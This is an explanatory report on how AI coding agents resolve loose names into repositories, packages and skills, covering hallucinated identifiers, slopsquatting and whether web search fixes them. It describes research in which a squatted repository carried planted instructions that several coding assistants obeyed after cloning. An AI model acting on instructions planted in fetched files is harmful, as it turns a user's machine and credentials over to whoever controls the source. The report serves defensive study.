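# Provenance checks before AI agents download external resources, and the limits of verifying by search

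## How an agent turns a name into a download

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents that write code or do other tasks on a computer often fetch files that other people have published, such as repositories (a project's files together with their history), packages (code bundled for other programs to use), model files, and skills (folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent installs to learn a task). In this report, a resource is anything an agent fetches from outside and may then run or follow as instructions.

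People ask for a resource by a loose name, such as the title of a project they read about, and the agent has to find the exact address to download it from. If a stranger controls that address, the stranger's files end up on the user's machine. A provenance check examines, before the download, who controls a resource, what its history is and whether the official developer points to it.

### Tools and permissions

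A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools such as web search, a file editor or a shell (the computer's command line). When the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and arguments, the harness runs the call and adds the output to the model's context, the text the model works from at the next step. This repeats until the model reports that the task is done. Coding assistants such as Cursor, Gemini CLI and Claude Code work this way, as does OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people talk to through messaging apps.

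*Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that a coding agent may run dozens of shell commands in a single task with no human reviewing each one. The commands run with the developer's own credentials and file permissions, so a bad install script can access whatever the developer can.

### Identifiers, and who may register them

An identifier is the exact string that selects one resource. A registry is a public service where people publish resources and look them up. Registries differ in the format of their identifiers and in their requirements for registering a new one, which are generally minimal.

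GitHub identifies a repository as owner/repository, where the owner is an account. Repository names must be unique only within an account, so many accounts can each have a repository called harborlight. Account names go to whoever claims them first. GitHub prohibits name squatting, which it defines as reserving a name or holding it inactive for later. The squatting that matters for agents is broader: it includes registering a name in the expectation that people or agents will fetch it by mistake, and someone doing this can easily keep the account active. GitHub considers releasing a name that is already taken only after a valid trademark complaint. Under its trademark policy, even a user name identical to a registered trademark is not necessarily a violation, so the owner part of an address doesn't prove affiliation with a company or project of that name.

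npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, mostly identify a package by a single name that doesn't include its owner. Anyone with an email address can register a name for free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. Both registries restrict some names. An npm name can begin with a scope, as in @scope/name, and outsiders cannot publish in a scope that an organization owns. PyPI prohibits a list of names and treats certain spelling variants as the same name. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team a list of names that language models tend to invent, anyone could still register 41 of them under those rules.

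ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw's skills. Each skill has a display name, which need not be unique, and a slug, a lowercase hyphenated string that the install command uses. The two can differ widely, which leads agents to invent skill names. ClawHub requires somewhat more than the package registries do. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, a new release stays out of search and installation until it passes automated security checks. But OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says the marketplace "is open to publishing". Impersonation is addressed after publication, when users report a listing or a brand's rightful owner files a claim with proof.

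OpenClaw has also added the owner to its install command. Its May 2026 documentation had users install a skill by its slug alone, while the current form in OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* is @owner/slug. This removes an ambiguity, but someone still has to know the right owner.

None of these registries commits to checking that whoever registers an available name is the developer users will have in mind. When researchers reported that agents fetch repositories from guessed addresses, GitHub replied that "creating repositories under available names is expected behavior."

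### Where the agent gets the identifier

Spira, Cohen and colleagues observe in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) that users typically give a coding assistant only a repository's name. People remember a project's name but rarely its owner, which is often an obscure personal account with no resemblance to the project. So the request leaves out the owner's half of the identifier, and the agent has to supply it from the model's memory, a search or a document.

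Memory here means the associations the model retained from its training data. It works well for famous old projects. For a project that appeared after the training data ends, the model has nothing to recall but tends to produce a plausible string anyway. When Spira and colleagues asked six models for clone commands, the models correctly resolved only repositories older than their training cutoff. The answers were wrong 92.4% of the time for recent repositories and 0.9% of the time for long-established ones. A hallucinated name is an identifier that a model produces but that does not belong to the intended resource, and often it belongs to no resource at all.

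Models also elaborate on false names that users supply. In a test from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user on a deadline asked for help with a nonexistent npm package, and 16 of 17 models treated it as real. One gave an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. The model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft, which gives the user less reason to check that it exists.

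An agent can search the web or the registry for current information that the model lacks, then take an identifier from the results. Accepting an identifier because a search returns it or seems to confirm it is search-based verification, and its reliability depends on whose content appears in the results.

Documents are the source that people think of least. A README (a project's introductory file), a tutorial or a list of dependencies may contain an install command, and Monperrus warns that an agent may simply run it. This can go wrong even when the document isn't malicious. Park's *Slopsquatting*, a research paper from the security company Trend Micro, describes an agent that gathered search snippets and READMEs from several programming languages, picked up a JavaScript term and used it as the name of a Python package without looking it up on PyPI.

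A clone command looks the same whether the agent copied the address from the developer's website or made it up, so a person who reviews only the command can't easily tell where the address came from.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer publishes a tool called harborlight at dkessler/harborlight. (The names and addresses in this example are fictitious.) A user who has read about the tool tells a coding agent to "clone harborlight."

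The agent first has to resolve the name to a complete address for the command. The model has no record of the owner, dkessler, so it puts the project's name in the owner's place and writes harborlight/harborlight. This is a reasonable guess, since many real projects have doubled addresses, such as the web framework Django at django/django. It is also very common, and all six models that Spira and colleagues tested produced doubled addresses. A check at this stage would make the agent search, or ask the user which harborlight they mean, before it chooses an address.

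The best time for a provenance check is after the agent has written the command but before it runs, because the exact address is known and nothing has been downloaded. Some harnesses already allow a check at this point. Monperrus shows how a hook in Claude Code, a small program that the harness starts before each tool call, receives the shell command and can block it. That hook detects scripts that go straight from the internet into the shell, but a similar hook could look up the owner of a repository. A fetch gate is code outside the model that refuses a download until the required checks have passed.

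The agent then runs the download command, and the result depends on what already exists on GitHub. If the account harborlight does not exist, the command fails and the agent has to try something else. If the account exists but has no such repository, the command also fails, although the account's holder could create one at any time. If there is a repository at the address, Git reports success in the same way whether it is the real one, an unrelated project with the same name, or one that a squatter put there to wait for this request.

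After that, the agent reads the files, often starting with the README, and follows the setup instructions or runs a script. A scanner could inspect the files before the agent reads them. A sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, could contain any code that runs, and a harness could ask the user to approve each command. These barriers are useful, but they all act after the agent has downloaded files from the wrong source.

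### Why the download is the decisive step

Downloading a package can be nearly as dangerous as running it, because installing a Python or JavaScript package can execute code from the package. Cloning a repository only copies files, but an agent can easily go on to execute instructions in those files, and may do so unprompted.

Spira and colleagues tested this on six coding assistants. They registered the owner name that models most often guessed for one popular repository, planted instructions in the files, and ran each assistant in sets of 20 trials. Gemini CLI and Cline opened the README unprompted right after cloning. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat opened it after a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project. Assistants also loaded instructions planted in project-rule files, where developers normally put lasting instructions for an assistant. Once the files were in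 place, the agents trusted them as much as legitimate project code. No assistant refused to proceed because of what the files contained, even when the instructions were crude and openly addressed to AI agents.

A wrong download did not always lead to harm. Among the trials that fetched the planted repository, its instructions took effect in 6 of 17 with Cursor CLI and 7 of 7 with Copilot Chat. But an assistant that happens not to open a file has not detected the attack, so a defender cannot rely on that outcome. OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4 Codex was the one partial exception. In separate tests with skills, it inspected the scripts beforehand and sometimes declined to run them, though a hidden script still succeeded in 4 of 10 trials. These were products of early 2026, and newer models may well be more cautious. Still, a defence that starts after the download depends on the agent questioning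 files that appear to be the ones its user requested.

### The earlier problem of invented packages

The concern began with packages, before agents were common. The security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and recorded which nonexistent packages they recommended. Lanyado then published a harmless package under one of the recurring names. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it had 30,000 downloads in three months. Registering such names to catch victims has since become known as slopsquatting.

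The first large measurement came from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) in *We Have a Package for You!*, published at USENIX Security in August 2025. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from Stack Overflow questions and from tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. To find out which packages the code needed, they extracted any install commands and also asked the model, once showing it the finished code and once the original task. They then checked every name against lists of all packages on PyPI and npm from January 2024.

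The models named 2.23 million packages, counting repetitions, and 440,445 of these, or 19.7%, did not exist. There were 205,474 distinct invented names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. Repetition matters more to an attacker than the average rate, because a name that returns every time is worth registering. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each of them ten more times. In these reruns, 43% of the names came back every time, while 39% never did.

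In April 2026 Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of their package mentions were invented, about the same rate as for the commercial models of 2024. Small open models still invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found rates between 16.1% and 47.9% for eight of them. Judging by registrations, attackers have not rushed to claim invented names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's five models invented, 25 had an owner about six months later. At least one of the 25 had carried malware, and researchers or defenders may hold some of the others.

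### Existence, identity and safety

The most obvious defence is to look the name up, but this catches a hallucinated name only until someone registers it. When the models wrote those 25 names, a lookup would have found nothing and stopped the installation. Six months later, the same lookup would have found a package. Spracklen and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that presence in a registry "does not confirm its credibility", and Park speaks of a "false sense of security".

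Whether a resource exists is therefore a separate question from whether it is the one the user intended, and both are separate from whether it is safe to use. The harborlight example can come out in several ways:

| What is at the address | Does it exist? | Is it the one intended? | Is it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dkessler/harborlight, in good order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| harborlight/harborlight, account unregistered | No | No | Nothing to run |
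| harborlight/harborlight, an exact copy of the original | Yes | No | For now |
| harborlight/harborlight, a copy with a hostile script | Yes | No | No |
| dkessler/harborlight, after a thief takes over the account | Yes | Yes | No |

The case in the last row happens to real projects. Park cites an npm module with more than 45,000 weekly downloads. Attackers released versions of it with a hidden backdoor, and a perfect identity check would have approved them.

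To avoid harming bystanders, Spira and colleagues filled their squatted repository with an exact copy of the genuine project and altered the files only on their own machine. A malware scanner would have been right to pass that repository, but people other than the developer controlled it and could have replaced its contents at any moment.

A scan covers only the files as they are that day, so an agent also needs to know who decides what the next download will contain. To identify that person or group, it needs a trust anchor, which is a reference to the official developer that someone has established independently of the resource. In the example, the agent needs a reason to trust dkessler that does not come from the repository itself.

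## How much a search before fetching helps

An agent that doesn't know who owns a repository can search for the owner. In July 2026, Spira and colleagues published the most detailed figures on whether this works. They first asked models for repository addresses without a search tool, then sent similar requests to coding assistants that could search the web. Finally, they put their own repository at a commonly guessed address and counted how often assistants fetched it.

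### Answers from memory

For the tests without search, Spira and colleagues chose ten recent repositories and five old ones. The recent ones dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's Trending page. The old ones dated from 2013 to 2018, and each had more than 180,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again. The researchers gave six models only the name of each repository, asked them to print a shell command to clone it, and repeated each request 100 times. If an answer contained several addresses, they counted the first because a user would most likely run that one.

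| Model | Wrong, ten recent repositories | Wrong, five old repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average | 92.4% | 0.9% |

For each recent repository, a model tended to name the owner correctly either every time or never, which the averages don't show. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent repository, none of the 100 answers named the right owner. Opus 4.5 has the best average because it was always right about two of the ten repositories and usually right about one more, though it was always wrong about the other seven.

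Spira and colleagues attribute the gap between old and recent projects to the models' training cutoffs. Across 100 queries, a model gave an average of 29.7 different addresses for a recent repository and 1.4 for an old one, which suggests it was guessing at the recent ones. However, the old repositories are also among the most popular on GitHub, so the comparison doesn't separate age from popularity. Models may also be bad at recalling the owner of an old but obscure project, since it appears in far less training data.

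A newer model has a later cutoff, but people keep publishing projects after it. Those are often the projects that users have just heard about and want to try.

Only some wrong answers give an attacker an opening. Of the 6,000 answers about recent repositories, 1,602 (27%) named an owner that did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered the name. Models often guess a large company or a plausible personal account, and many of those names are already taken. Depending on the model, 34% to 64% of the addresses had a real but unrelated owner. Up to 12% of a model's answers had a placeholder such as "username" in place of an owner, which an attacker cannot register either.

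The 27% counts only answers whose owner name a newcomer could claim. A wrong answer can also do damage when the name belongs to an unrelated owner. If that owner has a repository with the requested name, the user receives someone else's code without warning. The share of answers with a free owner name varied from 2.8% to 58% between projects. In 26 of the 60 pairings of model and project, a single address made up more than half of the answers. Where such an address is free, whoever registered it would intercept most of that model's requests for the project.

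### Answers after a search

The main experiment on searching used Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor, which can search the web before it acts but doesn't have to. Spira and colleagues ran it with three models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5) on five repositories, and varied the wording of the request. They recorded whether the assistant called its web-search tool before giving a clone command, then checked the address against GitHub. Of 1,500 runs, 1,381 gave a usable address.

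| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a search | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) | 939 |
| Without a search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) | 442 |
| All runs | 881 (63.8%) | 500 (36.2%) | 1,381 |

The assistant skipped the search in about a third of the runs, and those runs produced 438 of the 500 wrong addresses. The error rate was 36.2% overall (500 / 1,381) and 6.6% in the runs that included a search (62 / 939). If every run had included a search and had that same 6.6% error rate, there would have been about 91 wrong addresses instead of 500.

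This estimate depends on what a search would have done in the 442 runs that didn't include one. If searching had corrected only half of those runs, the overall error rate would have been 20.5%.

### Whether the searching made the difference

The assistant chose whether to search in each run, rather than being assigned at random, so the runs with and without a search might differ in other ways. Perhaps it searched when the project was easy to find and skipped the search when the request was hard.

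In ordinary conversation, models tend instead to search on the harder prompts. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models that could search. All four scored higher on the prompts for which they chose not to search, which suggests that they mostly skipped the search when they already knew enough. If Cursor CLI chose in the same way, its unsearched requests should have been the easy ones, but it got 99.1% of them wrong.

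Comparing different wordings of the request is a better test, because the wording changed how often the assistant searched while the model and the project stayed the same. For one repository, Sonnet 4.5 searched in 5% of runs when the request was "clone X", and 95% of its addresses were wrong. When the request was "I need to clone X", it searched every time and was never wrong. On three repositories, Gemini 3 Flash always searched and was always right when the request was "clone X", but never searched and was always wrong when the request was to print the command. The search probably explains these differences, since such small changes in wording are unlikely to affect the answer so much in any other way.

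An update to Cursor provides another comparison. In the January 2026 version, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 5% to 15% of runs for one project and never gave the correct address. In the April version, it searched in 95% of runs when asked to "clone X", and its error rate was 5.6%. Cursor's developers may have changed other things between the two versions. But when asked to print the command, the April version still searched in only 10% of runs and was wrong in 90%.

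The pattern also holds in a different application, Google's Gemini CLI. Spira and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash 50 times on each of the ten recent repositories. Based on their percentages, it gave 60 addresses after a search, 53 of them correct, and 227 without a search, none of them correct.

So searching very probably caused most of the improvement. The 6.6% figure is much less certain, because the errors that remained after a search were not spread evenly. One of the five projects shares its name with others, which Spira and colleagues describe as a collision "that search cannot resolve". When the request was "clone X", Gemini 3 Flash always searched for that project and still chose the wrong address 55% of the time. When the researchers asked for the clone command instead, all three models were wrong in about half of the runs. Those rates imply that this project accounts for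 most of the 62 errors.

Judging by the published rates, it also accounts for roughly 100 of the 442 runs without a search. If half of those had stayed wrong after a search and nearly all the other runs had come out right, the overall error rate would have been about 8%. This correction is small, but a different set of projects could change the result a lot. Someone who asks only for projects with distinctive names might see almost no errors after a search, but errors could be common for a project called "atlas" or "agent".

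Five repositories and three models are a small sample for estimating a general rate, no matter how many times the researchers repeated each request. One repository accounted for 540 of the 1,500 runs.

The experiment also had no attacker. Spira and colleagues registered nothing for these runs, so the real project competed in the search results only with what was already there. The 93.4% therefore measures how well a search corrects honest mistakes, not how well it resists someone who wants the agent to find the wrong repository. The project with the shared name suggests that a search may do poorly against such a person, since other people's repositories caused errors in about half of the runs without anyone trying to deceive the agent.

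Nor did anyone make an agent search when it would not have chosen to. A model may use search results less well when a harness imposes the search than when the model decides to search. Amani and colleagues provide partial evidence on this. They took the prompts for which each model had chosen to search and reran them with search switched off, which removes the self-selection. Another model graded the factual accuracy of the answers on a scale up to 5. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without, and Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash also did better with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had searched for 825 of the 1,000 prompts, scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. Identifying a repository's owner suits search better than most chat questions do, because there is one right answer and it is usually on the web.

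*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* tested package-name lookups that the model did not choose to make. In one test, users told small models to install packages that did not exist. Without any defence, the models' rates of invented names ranged from 46.6% to 92.5%. Supplying retrieved information gave strong resistance even in a model with 4 billion parameters. But some of the study's defences increased the number of invented names when small models wrote in less common programming languages. A compulsory search therefore needs testing with the model and registry it will be used with.

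### What makes an agent search

Whether an agent uses its search tool depends on the model, the application and the wording of the request. Spira and colleagues ran six models in Cursor CLI on the ten recent repositories, with the same request each time. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 searched in 59% to 99% of runs and had error rates of 1.5% to 8%. Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no errors in 155 usable answers. Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, searched in only 31% of runs. It was right every time it searched and wrong in all other cases, so its average error rate was 71.5%.

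Gemini CLI searched even less, in about 15% of its 500 runs. It gave no usable address in over 40% of the runs, which is unhelpful but safe. When it did give one, the address was wrong 82% of the time. Spira and colleagues' comparison of Gemini CLI with Cursor CLI also involves different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the application, which they conclude is the critical variable. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 within Cursor CLI shows that the choice of model can matter just as much.

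The effect of wording is the hardest to anticipate. This table gives averages over the five repositories in the wording experiment, with 20 runs for each combination of model, repository and request:

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash: searched | Gemini 3 Flash: wrong | Sonnet 4.5: searched | Sonnet 4.5: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
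| "print a shell command to clone X" | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 behaved much like Gemini 3 Flash. No wording in the table works for every model, and Sonnet searches least with the wording that makes Gemini search most. Direct questions worked better. When the researchers asked "what's the git clone command for" the project they tested most, all three models searched every time, and at most 5% of their addresses were wrong. But the same question failed about half the time for the project with the shared name. A developer who tests an agent with one phrasing can get a near-perfect result that might not hold for users who phrase the request differently.

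Some of the variation comes from an application's instructions to its model about when to search. Amani and colleagues separated the effect of these instructions from the models' own tendencies by moving the instructions between OpenAI models. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 of the 1,000 prompts, compared with 478 with GPT-5.3-chat's instructions. GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. Rewriting the instructions changes how often a model searches, but a model that rarely searches may still search rarely afterward.

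A clone request may also lack the cues that prompt a model to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 questions about news from after their training cutoffs and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the others, but they relied partly on wording. On a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching and then answering correctly, they scored 0.83 to 0.85 on news questions that contained a year or a word such as "recent", and 0.57 to 0.58 on news questions without such cues. The two groups contained different questions, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

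The request "clone harborlight" contains no date or other sign that the project is new. It also reads as an instruction rather than a factual question. This could be why Sonnet 4.5 so often went straight to the clone command, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

Models also sometimes answer that they lack information without searching for it. In the same study, Mistral Small had a search tool but did not use it for 152 of 191 news questions. For 90 of those, it answered that it did not have enough information. When it did search, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly.

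### From a wrong address to a harmful action

In the third experiment, Spira and colleagues ran 20 trials with each of the six coding assistants, using the planted repository from the previous section. They recorded separately whether the assistant fetched the repository and whether it then acted on the instructions in the files.

All six assistants fetched the planted repository, and the lowest rate was 20% of trials. The paper's discussion of these trials gives 65% as the highest rate, but its abstract gives a maximum of 85% for repositories, which matches Cursor CLI's 17 fetches in 20 trials.

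Fetch counts and behaviour after a fetch can rank agents in opposite orders. In 20 trials each, Copilot Chat fetched the planted repository 7 times and Cursor CLI fetched it 17 times, but Copilot Chat was far more likely to act on the instructions after fetching. Copilot Chat would therefore look much safer if an evaluation counted only fetches, and much less safe if it looked only at behaviour after a fetch. Overall, the attack worked 7 times on Copilot Chat and 6 times on Cursor CLI. These counts give only rough estimates, since 7 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 59%.

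A search before fetching affects only the first number. If Copilot Chat had always found the right repository, its tendency to follow planted instructions would not have mattered in this experiment, but it would still matter whenever a search returned the wrong one. These trials don't measure how often searches would return the wrong repository with an attacker involved, because the planted repository was meant to catch guesses, and the paper describes no effort to make it appear in search results.

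Some assistants do stop at the second stage. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested whether coding agents would install a package from an untrusted registry. When the registry was at an external web address, both models tested in GitHub's Copilot CLI, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, caught the problem in all ten runs, as did Opus in Claude Code. Cursor and all three models tested in OpenAI's Codex installed the package. The paper attributes Copilot CLI's result to the security guidance in its prompts. When the same package came from a server on the user's own machine, Copilot CLI's models missed the problem despite that guidance.

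### Models released since

Newer models have replaced all six that Spira and colleagues tested without search. By August 2026, *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in restricted environments, was testing Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5 in place of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Google has replaced Gemini 2.5. The exact percentages for each model are therefore out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the clone experiments on the newer models.

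Amani and colleagues also analysed 171,264 conversations that users of four chatbots had donated, and found that searching had become more common on every platform. Newer models built for step-by-step reasoning searched more often than older ones. If coding agents have followed the same trend, they will skip fewer searches than Cursor CLI did in early 2026.

A model that readily searches in conversation may not do so before an installation. Sonnet 4.6 searched for most of the chat prompts from Amani and colleagues, but in separate skill experiments by Spira and colleagues, it chose an unregistered name in 127 of 140 installations. Churilov also found that five models, including Sonnet 4.6, still invent package names when they answer from memory.

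Anyone who repeats the clone experiment will need new repositories. The ten projects from 2025 may now be in models' training data, so models could answer correctly from memory. To find out whether an agent searches when it needs to, a tester should use projects created after the model's training cutoff, include some that share names with other projects, and vary the wording of the request.

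## What a search result does not establish

In the cloning experiments, the user always named a project that existed, and the search only had to find its owner. People also ask agents for things they can't name, such as a skill that watches a server's memory use. Even if no such skill exists, a web search will return plenty of pages about servers and memory. Those pages don't show that anyone has published a skill under the name the agent expects, or that a skill with that name does what the user wants, so the agent can make a mistake even when no attacker is involved.

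### Asking agents to recommend a skill

In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents recommend skills that nobody has published. They sent 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations: four models called directly and eight agents, such as Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6. Of the prompts, 5,000 were questions from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News asking for a tool, plugin or skill, and many of them have no matching skill. The other 10,000 each described a published skill and asked for its name, so a right answer always existed. These skills were among the most popular on SkillsMP, a catalogue of more than 1.7 million.

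Most of the models had finished training before December 2025, when Anthropic published the standard format for skills. To rule out outdated knowledge as the explanation, Yuan and colleagues gave 11 of the 12 configurations a web-search tool and confirmed that it worked. They told the models to search first and to return an empty list rather than guess. Only Claude Opus 4.7, which had newer training data, ran without search. They don't report how often the other models searched.

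The researchers searched SkillsMP, ClawHub and several other collections for every recommended name, then searched GitHub for a skill file with that name. They counted a name as invented only if both searches found nothing. This is generous to the models, because a name passes if any skill has it, whatever that skill does.

| Configuration | Distinct names | Invented | Share invented | Prompts with no name |
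|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,039 | 2,982 | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,602 | 363 | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5,771 | 2,965 | 51.4% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (no search) | 2,051 | 753 | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 234 | 81 | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3,770 | 1,100 | 29.2% | 76.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini | 4,677 | 1,193 | 25.5% | 56.1% |
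| OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini | 1,231 | 287 | 23.3% | 92.2% |

The remaining four configurations ran smaller open models in OpenCode, and these models invented between 27.5% and 62.0% of the names they gave. Across all 12 configurations, the average was 43.1% on the forum questions and 29.4% on the descriptions. Models may have invented some names on the forum questions because no suitable skill existed, but they also invented names when the right skill was available.

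Many of the invented names were generic phrases for an ability, such as handling files or editing text. Others were the names of familiar products, including a code editor and an ad blocker, that nobody had published as skills. Searching for either kind returns many relevant pages, so the model finds apparent support for a name that no skill registry contains. Yuan and colleagues write that "web search runs the wrong check." Checking a different kind of registry can give the same false support, since 15% of the invented skill names matched an existing package on PyPI or npm.

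The models often produced names that fit a skill's purpose but were not its identifier. Given the description of retellai-common-errors, a skill that helps with faults in a service called Retell AI, GLM-4.5 produced four different names as the researchers varied the randomness of its output. All four described the skill sensibly, but all were wrong. To show the danger, the researchers published a harmless skill under one of the invented names, and Claude Code installed it.

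### How silence lowers the rate

The rate in the table is the number of distinct invented names divided by the number of distinct names the configuration recommended. A prompt that gets no name adds nothing to either number, so an agent can lower its rate by recommending nothing for hard requests, without getting better at finding skills.

Suppose two agents each receive 100 requests for different skills and find the right one for 50. The first agent invents a name for each of the other 50, so 50% of the names it gives are invented. The second invents 10 names and gives none for the remaining 40 requests, so 17% of its names are invented (10 out of 60). The second agent is safer, but it has found no more skills than the first.

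GPT-5.4-mini's 6.5% rate of invented names can't be explained entirely by its naming no skills on 52.5% of prompts, which Yuan and colleagues give as the main reason. Opus 4.7 named none slightly more often, yet over a third of the names it gave were invented. GPT-5.4-mini also named 5,207 distinct real skills, more than any other configuration, while Sonnet 4.6 named 2,970. But inside OpenClaw and OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini invented about a quarter of its names. Those agents used different software and a different search tool, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

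Dividing the number of distinct invented names by the number of prompts gives a different ranking. Claude Code produced one distinct invented name per 185 prompts, GPT-5.4-mini one per 41 and Sonnet 4.6 one per 5. By this measure, Claude Code exposed users to the fewest invented names, although its published rate is five times that of GPT-5.4-mini. It gave no name for nine out of ten prompts.

The 49.4% rate counts each distinct name once, so it is not the chance that Sonnet's next recommendation will be invented. If eight of ten answers name the same real skill and the other two contain different invented names, 20% of the answers are wrong, but two of the three distinct names are invented, a rate of 67%. Repeating an invented name lowers the rate relative to the share of wrong answers, because the name is still counted only once. Someone testing an agent would learn more by using requests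 with a known answer and reporting how often the agent names the right skill, a real but wrong one, an invented one, or none.

### Why search works better for cloning

After a search, 93.4% of Cursor CLI's clone addresses were correct. The skill results don't contradict this, because the agent starts with different information in each task. Someone who asks to clone a project gives its real name, which appears next to the owner on the repository's page, so searching for the name can turn up the owner, the missing half of the identifier. The skill prompts contained a need or a description, and the agent had to find an exact string that might share no words with the request.

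The agent also had to recognise when no suitable skill existed. Search engines rarely return an empty page, so a search for a skill that doesn't exist usually still returns loosely related results. After a few attempts, a person might conclude that nobody has made the skill, but a model instructed to recommend skills can instead present the most relevant phrase as the name of one.

The two sets of figures also measure different things, since the cloning study counted runs and the skill study counted distinct names. Yuan and colleagues didn't run any configuration both with and without search, so their results don't show how many inventions the search prevented. Search may have prevented many, even though these rates remained.

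Choosing packages for a program is an intermediate case, since the user describes the program and the agent decides what it needs. In tests from 2025, Park found that coding agents with step-by-step reasoning and web search invented about half as many package names as plain models. The figure is rough because Park ran the agents by hand, and only on the ten tasks out of 100 that had led to the most invented names.

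Even a search of the right registry can miss a resource that exists. Spira and colleagues searched ClawHub for three financial skills, using English requests. All three existed, but their documentation was in Chinese, and none appeared in the first ten results. ClawHub's search considers a skill's description, which favours skills written in the language of the request. An agent that relied on those results would have concluded that the skills didn't exist, or picked something else.

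Yuan and colleagues propose that an agent should recommend a skill only after matching its name to a skill file in a trusted index. A general web search could still suggest candidates, but an article about the topic would no longer count as evidence that the skill exists.

### Other ways to check a name

The easiest check is to ask the model whether a name is real. Yuan and colleagues asked seven models about a mix of real and invented skill names. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real names a model accepts and the share of invented names it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%, as does always answering no. The models scored 51% when the invented names were their own and 53% when the names came from other models. They answered no about nine times in ten, so they rejected 91% of their own invented names but recognised only 10% of the real ones. The question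 tests whether a name seems familiar or plausible to the model, which is also the basis on which the model produced the invented names.

A review step had the same weakness. Four open models reviewed their own recommendations and removed any name they couldn't verify. The average share of invented names fell from 40.8% to 33.2%, but the share of prompts for which the models gave no names rose from 73.9% to 87.4%. After the review, Ministral-3 8B gave no names for 99.3% of prompts, and 65.0% of the few names it still gave were invented, up from 61.3%.

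Filters for near-misspellings count the single-character edits between a name and known names, and usually flag a name that is one or two edits from a real one. This catches typing errors, but the invented skill names were a median of six edits from the nearest of 22,805 real skills, and only 9.3% were close enough to look like misspellings. Invented package names can be much closer to real ones. Churilov found that 81 of the 104 package names that all five tested models invented were within two edits of a registered package. But npm has about 4.2 million names and PyPI about 857,000, so a short distance to one of them is weak evidence of a mistake.

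### Limiting answers to real names

Giving the model a list of real names reduced invented names far more. For each prompt, Yuan and colleagues retrieved the ten skills whose names and descriptions were closest in meaning to the request, then told the model to recommend only from those ten. They tested this on 2,000 prompts with the same four open models. In the table, "right skill" is the share of requests answered with the correct name, counting only requests for which a correct skill existed.

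| Model | Invented: before | Invented: with list | No name: before | No name: with list | Right skill: before | Right skill: with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 8B | 61.3% | 1.6% | 81.9% | 74.2% | 1.7% | 12.9% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 46.4% | 10.0% | 70.2% | 63.0% | 2.2% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 77.0% | 76.2% | 16.5% | 10.0% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 30B | 22.8% | 0.6% | 66.5% | 58.4% | 20.7% | 16.0% |
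| Average | 40.8% | 3.2% | 73.9% | 68.0% | 10.3% | 13.6% |

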